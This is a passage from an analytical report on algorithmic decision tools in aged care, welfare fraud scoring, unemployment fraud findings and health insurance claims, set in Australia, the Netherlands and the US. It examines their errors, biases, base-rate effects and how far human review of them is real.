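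The regional figures are the best evidence for this argument. A range from 20% to 60% is hard to explain by need alone, although some regions may have older or sicker populations, and Pugh didn't give figures adjusted for this. A stronger test would be to send two assessors to the same people and compare their recommendations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave funds unspent because they can't find a carer. When an MP complained that the new programme had underspent by A$1.4 billion, the aged care minister blamed providers' limited capacity.

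A formula can also be consistent without being accurate. Suppose two women each need 30 hours of care a week. One assessor gives the first woman 24 hours, and another gives the second 36. A formula that gives them both 30 is better, but one that gives them both 20 is just as consistent and leaves both worse off than either assessor did. To choose between the formula and the assessors, an agency would have to compare the hours awarded with the hours people turned out to need. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that an assessment is useful only if it predicts the services a person requires, and reports that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

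A formula makes the final step uniform, which is a real gain, but people with the same needs can still get different levels of support if assessors record those needs differently. In Idaho, one assessor might choose "assistance" where another would choose "total support", and the software would then allot different amounts of money. Australian assessors conduct about 24% of IAT assessments by phone, where they can't watch someone get out of a chair. Pugh accepted that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it".

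These objections are better reasons to test a formula and allow exceptions than to return to unguided judgment. An agency could use the formula's level as the default, let assessors depart from it if they give written reasons, and compare how often they do so in each region. If assessors in one region raised far more people to the top level than assessors elsewhere did, the agency could see this and ask why.

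### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's response

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had reported on Robodebt and the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments, published an investigation of the IAT on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal power to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

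The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other on having a body to audit them. He said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A departmental email from October 2025 said the algorithm was not a black box, since independent experts could examine it, but also that the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a formula can be simple to its designers but opaque to a family that can't see part of it. The department published more about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this to reproduce a result.

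UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all the assessors who enter the answers had the required clinical qualifications. This undermines the department's defence that skilled assessors make the algorithm's results reliable. The Ombudsman also concluded that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He had found a similar failure in the job-seeker system.

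The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint in the investigation, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case shows that the system can produce a result that is hard to defend, but not how often it does. The Ombudsman's findings about law, oversight and openness are much firmer because they don't depend on the error rate.

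He made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the staff who make the formal decision could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

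Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a Senate committee has since called for a law that would let a person intervene during the assessment, and that a Senate bill is meant to restore human oversight. If the assessor can correct a level during the assessment, a mistake may never take effect. Under a referral process, the algorithm's level is the default, and an older person may have to manage with that level of care until someone at the department reads the file.

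## Fraud scores and automated fraud findings in welfare

Many welfare agencies use software to choose whom to investigate. The software gives each person a risk score based on their predicted chance of fraud or error, and officials investigate the highest-scoring cases. Unlike the home care formulas, the score doesn't set anyone's entitlement, so agencies can describe it as a way to direct staff time.

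People can lose money before an official has decided anything. Suppose a mother gets €900 a month towards childcare. The software flags her, and the agency holds her payments for two months while it asks for her contract, payslips and proof that she paid her share of the fees. An official finds nothing wrong and pays her the missing €1,800. The agency records a correct decision and no penalty, but her nursery fees were due while the payments were on hold. If she can't find the contract, the agency may also reclaim what it paid her before the flag.

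A fraud flag can change how an official reads a claimant's file. An official who would treat a missing signature as an oversight in a randomly chosen file may treat it as evidence of fraud in one the software has marked as risky. If the agency then trains the software on what officials found, their closer scrutiny of flagged people will make the software look better at identifying fraud than it is.

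Being investigated is frightening even for people who keep their benefits. The Danish authorities use an algorithm to predict whether people who claim to be single really are. One person told Amnesty International that being investigated was like "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government, through its tax authority, pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. From 2011 the tax authority focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. It increased that focus after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

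In 2013 the authority began using a "risk classification model", which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application or change with these on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and produced a score from 0 to 1. Each month, officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The authority also said that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

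One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator confirmed from records that the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the authority said the model had used it since 2013. The authority removed the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors. The director of the benefits department said being a foreigner was never enough by itself for a high score. The regulator still found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory because the authority could have used less intrusive information.

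The model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Staff did look up second nationalities in a separate hunt for organised fraud, which mostly targeted childcare providers. In July 2017 the authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director admitted that this statement was wrong or incomplete.

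Officials who reviewed a high-scoring application couldn't see which indicators had raised its score. If an official had known, for example, that the score was raised by a nursery 40 kilometres from the family's home, asking where the mother worked might have settled the matter. Without that information, the official had to check the whole application and usually asked the parent for documents. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

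Amnesty says payments were suspended as soon as a family was selected. The regulator found only that a manual review could delay payment. The authority said it paid any arrears once an official had approved the application, but on either account the family went without the money during the wait.

### Separating the model from the recovery rules

Much of the worst harm came from what the authority did after it found an error. It could reclaim everything it had paid if the childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parent had paid their own share late or incompletely. If a couple received €12,000 for the year and underpaid the nursery by €150, this all-or-nothing rule required them to repay all of it, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros.

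Officials could label parents as fraudsters for any error, however small. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Parents in this category couldn't repay in instalments. Amnesty, citing the parliamentary inquiry, says the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The threshold left no room for officials' judgment, even though it required no machine learning.

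The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. These policies would have ruined the couple in the example even if a neighbour's tip or a random check had led officials to them. The model influenced which families officials examined, while the recovery rules determined how much a family lost.

A rough calculation suggests the model selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 in the six years from 2013 to 2018. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The comparison is uncertain because the 0.8 rule may have sent officials more than 100 cases a month, and not everyone who came forward was necessarily a victim. But the scandal also included organised-fraud investigations and cases from before 2013, which can't be attributed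 to the model.

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. In its earlier work on Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had called the extent of that role unclear, which fits the evidence better. Amnesty focuses on the algorithm but doesn't claim that it caused all the harm.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month. The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the affair (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)). It later imposed a €3.7 million fine for a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters that included some of the same parents (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)).

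The regulator warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in government since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

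### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag innocent people if fraud is rare enough. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 3% of the applications are fraudulent. A model that flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 10% of the honest ones would flag 240 fraudulent applications and 970 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
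| Applications | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |

Of the 1,210 people it flags, 970 (80%) are honest. In general, if p is the share of applications that are fraudulent, s the share of fraudulent applications that the software flags, and f the share of honest ones that it flags, then

share of flagged people who are honest = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

With the same software, the result changes greatly with p:

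| Share of applications that are fraudulent | Share of flagged people who are honest |
|---|---|
| 3% | 80% |
| 21% | 32% |
| 50% | 11% |

An agency that tests its software on old investigation files, where perhaps half the people had broken a rule, could expect about one flag in nine to be wrong. If it then uses the software on everyone who applies, four flags in five could be wrong. An official who has heard about the test results would open each file expecting to find fraud.

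The 3% in the example comes from Amsterdam, where an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates estimated the rate of fraud in welfare applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when there was so little fraud.

Agencies can fairly reply that they will investigate somebody whether or not they use a score. If officials picked 1,210 of these applicants at random, they would find about 36 frauds and investigate 1,174 honest people. To find 240 frauds at random, they would have to investigate 8,000 people, including 7,760 honest ones. With the software, they find 240 frauds and investigate 970 honest people, an eighth as many.

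Older methods were often worse than random checks. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises Amsterdam on welfare policy, said the city wanted to check only the people who really needed checking. Relying on other people's suspicions can also be intrusive and unfair. In 1984 a Dutch mother of three, Albine Grumböck, learned that a neighbour who worked at the welfare office had been secretly recording a male friend's visits to her. The office cut her benefits, and she had to go to court to get the decision overturned.

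The agencies' argument holds only if the software works about as well on real applicants as it did in tests, and if cheaper selection doesn't lead agencies to investigate more people. Even when fewer honest people are investigated overall, the same ones may be investigated repeatedly. Random selection gives everyone the same chance each year, but a model may select an honest single mother every year because her circumstances haven't changed.

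### Rotterdam's model and its critics

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city sent about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients for re-examination. Lighthouse obtained the model and its code, as well as the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a file of charts. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

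According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by mistake. If about 32% of the people the model selected had broken one, about 685 of every 1,000 had done nothing wrong, compared with 790 of every 1,000 chosen at random. That would be 105 fewer unnecessary checks per 1,000, a much smaller benefit than in the example above.

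To see how the model treated particular groups, Lighthouse made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The model put women in its high-risk group 1.25 times as often as men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as fluent speakers. When Lighthouse combined several characteristics, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

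These tests show that the model reacted to sex and language, but not whether it was more often wrong about women or migrants. Lighthouse could not check that because the city did not disclose which people in the data had broken a rule. The training data gives other reasons to distrust the scores. Age was the most important input, yet only 52 people under 27 were included, where a representative set would have had about 880. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, more than twice the share in the random sample.

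Gemeente Rotterdam defended itself in a 2023 letter to councillors, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, by distinguishing re-examinations from fraud investigations. According to the city, a re-examination is a periodic interview in which an income consultant checks whether the benefit still fits the person's situation. The city said that consultants followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had picked the person, and that its fraud investigations used no algorithm and always began with a specific tip or report.

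This would be a strong defence if consultants treated the two groups alike. The city could check this by comparing how often consultants demanded further documents or cut benefits after finding a similar mistake in each group. Lighthouse reports that some people the model selected faced much more than an interview, including home visits where investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, also found in *gekleurde technologie* that people couldn't properly tell what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination.

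Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own checks found bias that it couldn't remove. The 2023 letter also confirmed that the city had paused work on a replacement.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fairer one

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The model was to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. An investigator would still examine each flagged application, and could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

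It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and whether they had received benefits before. It left out sex, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect and consulted outside experts.

The first version was nevertheless biased. Lighthouse Reports published these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

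| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the figures imply that officials thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applications were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, reducing the gap in one measure generally widens it in another. The rates also depend on officials' judgment, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

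The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that people of some nationalities would not be needlessly investigated more often than others. To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors counted for less, and similar cases involving Western nationalities counted for more. The city did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

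In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse attributes the excess flags mainly to a threshold that was too low. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. This is the base-rate problem again, and the city could have reduced it by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, since few people in each group were wrongly flagged among the 1,600 applications.

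The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. When asked in 2025 about using AI to assess welfare applicants, Bodaar said, "We're not going to do that anymore." Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to a biased human process was also a decision.

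His objection is fair, but the pilot still supports the advisory council's caution. Amsterdam took more care than most agencies, yet its tests didn't predict how the model would behave on live applications. The city found out only because it ran a pilot, measured the results by group and was willing to stop.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. By 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming its algorithm discriminated against disabled people and people on low incomes. Without such an audit, the agency has little basis for denying the claim.

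### Michigan lets software find people guilty

Michigan's unemployment agency went much further than these European agencies by having its $52 million computer system, MiDAS, issue fraud findings itself. According to Government Technology, it did so without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going back as far as 2007. People who sued the state said that MiDAS sent a questionnaire to people it flagged and, as in Robodebt, treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding against them.

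A state audit found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency hadn't properly notified people of the fraud accusations against them, so they couldn't appeal in time. When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a separate state review. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that the 93% applied to cases the computer had decided alone. The rate therefore doesn't apply to all unemployment claims or to all 53,633 fraud findings. Some people the state cleared of fraud may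 still have received too much money by mistake.

The state then extended its review to cases in which staff had some involvement. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that by August 2017 the state had examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000, or 70%. In these cases, the lack of an appeal was poor evidence that the fraud finding was correct.

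The review also provides rare evidence about what a person adds to an automated finding. MIRS News Service reports that the state reversed 85% of the findings in one group, apparently those the computer had made alone. The state reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure their contribution exactly. But the state still withdrew nearly 10,000 fraud findings that had involved an investigator.

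In August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases and said only trained staff would decide them from then on. A settlement in a federal lawsuit made that change binding in 2017. The agency also began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Another case, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, took much longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The case ended in a $20 million settlement after those affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), which puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

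People could still lose income on suspicion of fraud after Michigan returned fraud decisions to staff. The state had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, after international fraud rings targeted unemployment agencies during the pandemic. It had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but any honest claimants among them also went unpaid while they waited for staff to review their cases.

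## Quotas, time per case and approval screens

An organisation that promises human review usually records how many cases each reviewer completes, and sometimes how long each case takes. These records can show whether the reviewer had time to read the file. Some of the most revealing records come from American health insurers. Many states require these insurers to have a doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds.

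### Signing denials in batches at Cigna

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test to find out why his bones hurt. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, sent a letter signed by one of its staff doctors, refusing to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". That doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to internal records that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described in 2023.

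Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which listed the illnesses for which Cigna considered each test or treatment acceptable. The software flagged a claim if the diagnosis didn't match the list, and a doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

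At that rate, 300,000 denials take the doctors a combined 100 hours. If reading a file takes five minutes, they could have read at most 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the total, and only by spending no time on the rest.

The number of denials is strong evidence even without the timings. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had about 330 hours, or less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna's managers could have made the same calculation, because the company gave its doctors a monthly scorecard with these counts.

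Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and former Cigna doctors said the scorecards counted denials. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna's account is therefore hard to accept, although PxDx may also have approved many claims.

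Cigna sometimes used PxDx on claims it would otherwise have paid without reading the file. Under the older process, a nurse screened a claim before a doctor reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014 it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Nobody would read the file either way, but claims that didn't match the list would be refused by default instead of paid.

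Muney argued that the system cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that patients could appeal. He is right that a quick denial isn't necessarily wrong. If the list is sound, a doctor who spent ten minutes on the file would often reach the same result. But matching two codes leaves out everything else in the file, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

Van Terheyden's first appeal failed because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through that. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have since sued in California, alleging that PxDx breaches the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

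### UnitedHealth's targets for length of stay

The dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth, is mainly about targets. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of six million earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, runs the tool for several insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

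At naviHealth, case managers collect the patient's records, run the tool and decide whether to press for more care. A doctor makes the final decision if the company may refuse to pay. In 2022, the company's target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, according to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT. In 2023 the target was less than 1%.

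The target applies to a case manager's patients as a group. Their combined stay can exceed the tool's prediction by no more than 1%. One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the allowance would be 4.6 days. Nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose prescribed intravenous treatment ran 16 days past the predicted discharge date. Keeping one such patient in care would take more than three times the allowance, so other patients would have to leave earlier than predicted for the case manager to meet the target.

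Even if the tool's predictions are right on average, a case manager can miss the target by bad luck. Suppose stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of six days, and the case manager has no influence over them. A group of 27 patients would then exceed the target about 44% of the time. With about 580 patients a year, the case manager would still miss it about one year in four. To meet such a target reliably, a case manager has to shorten people's stays.

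The change from 3% to 1% may overstate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 target explicitly counted short stays, which the 2022 document didn't mention. Counting these stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, makes the target easier to meet.

UnitedHealth said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, but wouldn't apply it to an individual patient's care. Former employees said that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal. One, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines as well as performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. Ross and Herman interviewed only a few former employees, who may not be typical, but the evidence that the targets existed doesn't depend on their accounts.

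Time was also a problem, though a very different one from Cigna's. A case manager working 40 hours a week has about an hour and a half for each patient with a caseload of 27, and an hour with a caseload of 40, as in one recent week. That time has to cover collecting documents, attending meetings and talking to families, and the case manager said it was impossible to do it all properly. But an hour a week is enough to learn that a patient still can't climb the stairs at home, and the target discourages the case manager from acting on it.

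The doctors were supposed to provide a separate check. In 2021, staff complained internally that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of this complaint and that it trained its doctors to read all of a patient's documents.

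### UnitedHealth's defence and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that nH Predict does not decide coverage. According to the court filing, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it. The company says about 122 doctors make all the refusals, assessing each patient individually against Medicare's rules without relying on the tool.

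The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. If the prediction is ten days too short, a coordinator may review the case ten days early and consider stopping payment, and every extra review is another chance for a mistaken refusal. Gary Bent, a retired professor recovering from brain surgery, had two refusals overturned on appeal in 2022. A third refusal came within days and was not overturned. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis.

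An earlier case also casts doubt on the claim that the doctors don't rely on the tool. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth doctor cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case can't establish how naviHealth's doctors treated UnitedHealth's patients.

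UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate report cited by Hoerner (2025). Senator Blumenthal (2025) points out that the increase came as insurers were investing heavily in predictive technology, though the insurers denied that the technology made the final decisions.

These figures are weaker evidence about nH Predict than they seem. They cover requests for approval before care begins, known as prior authorisation, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. They also include rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool. A general drive to cut costs could have produced the same rise.

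Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, *Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed its nH Predict tool to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated and paid the staff who make care recommendations. The court left the question of whether the tool decides coverage for later.

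An answer could take some time. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence and arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

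### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

Prior authorisation is routine in Medicare Advantage but rare in traditional Medicare, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use tools such as AI to help review selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

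A licensed clinician must review every request that the company intends to refuse, and every claim that goes to review after treatment. If done properly, these reviews would rule out a system like PxDx. But CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, which lists human review as a safeguard, sets no minimum review time and no daily limit on reviews per clinician, though it does penalise companies for being late. It also says that clinicians "confirm" that a request fails Medicare's criteria, which could encourage them to start from the software's answer.

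CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from their refusals. It does not pay for refusals that are overturned, and it pays a company only once per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and pays companies less if their decisions are inaccurate. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.

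How well this discourages wrong refusals depends partly on how often doctors challenge them. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests at $200 each and every challenge succeeds. If doctors challenge 60 of them, the company keeps $8,000, but if they challenge only 5, it keeps $19,000. Doctors may be more persistent than patients with a $350 bill, because they know the rules and resubmitting is part of their work. If they aren't, CMS would have to rely on its audits to find the errors.

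The early data presented to Congress came from hospitals, which reported longer waits for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. This could mean either that clinicians are reading files carefully or that requests are sitting in a queue. EFF, a digital rights group, has sued for records of the trial and says little is known about the AI systems involved. CMS already requires the companies to report data on their decisions. If it also collected the time clinicians spend on each refusal, outsiders could check whether they had enough time for the required review.

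### What time records can prove

The calculation for Cigna works for any office that knows its average time per case. If reviewers spend an average of a minutes on each case, and reading a file takes at least r minutes, then

share of files they could have read ≤ a / r.

If a file takes five minutes to read, the limits are:

| Average time per case | Largest share of files reviewers could have read |
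|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 0.4% |
| 1 minute | 20% |
| 3 minutes | 60% |
| 5 minutes or more | 100% |

These are upper limits, and reviewers may have read far fewer files. A judge who decides 600 appeals in 1,600 working hours has an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes for each. If reading a file takes two hours, the judge has time to read all 600 but may still have skimmed many of them. The result also depends on r, the time a proper reading takes, which someone has to measure.

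An average also hides how reviewers divide their time. Suppose an official spends one minute on each of 90 cases and 51 minutes on each of the other 10. The average is six minutes, the same as for a colleague who spends six minutes on every case. If the 90 quick decisions are all refusals, the people refused get much less consideration than the average suggests. Publishing the spread of times separately for approvals and refusals would help an office detect this.

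The design of the approval screen can distort these comparisons. Suppose an official reads every file for two minutes, accepts the software's recommendation with a click, and has to spend four minutes writing a reason to reject it. The log will show two minutes for each acceptance and six for each rejection, which makes it look as if the official considered the rejections more carefully. Requiring an equally detailed reason for either choice would remove this distortion and the incentive to agree, though officials might paste in standard wording. Recording reading and writing time separately would make the log more informative.

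Even a long review may not be independent of the software's prediction. A doctor who has seen a predicted discharge date of tomorrow may spend much of a half-hour review looking for evidence that the patient is ready to leave. An insurer could test for this by hiding the predicted date from a random half of its doctors and comparing how often each group refuses further care.

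## Field studies of how frontline staff use the tools

Time records show how long a reviewer had for each case but not how the reviewer used the tool, so researchers have watched and interviewed staff in courts, police departments, child welfare agencies and banks. Staff in these studies respond to a tool in five main ways: they follow its output, ignore it, adjust the inputs to get the output they want, cite it to justify a decision they have already made, or ask someone for an exception. The same person may do several of these in one morning.

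Most of the detailed studies come from American criminal courts. Within a few days of an arrest, a judge decides whether to keep the person in jail until trial or release them, perhaps with conditions such as bail or electronic monitoring. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge does not have to follow the score.

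### Following the score when time is short

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts over a year and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Court staff most often estimated that a hearing lasted five minutes. One judge got the risk assessment reports only as the case began, and judges in three of the courts said defendants frequently had no lawyer to explain their side.

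Another judge said that when he runs into court without having prepared, he opens the file and goes straight to the score because he has no time for the rest. When he has longer, he tries to work out what produced a high score and whether he agrees with the recommendation. With the same tool and rules, a score he treats as advice when he has time becomes close to a decision when he is rushed. His account is more direct evidence than workload records that time pressure leads to deference.

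Some judges relied on the score only in certain cases. One found it most useful when it was very high or very low, since a middling score gave her little information. But extreme scores aren't always reliable. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) reports that outside reviewers of a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania recommended dropping its high-risk category because it wasn't accurate enough.

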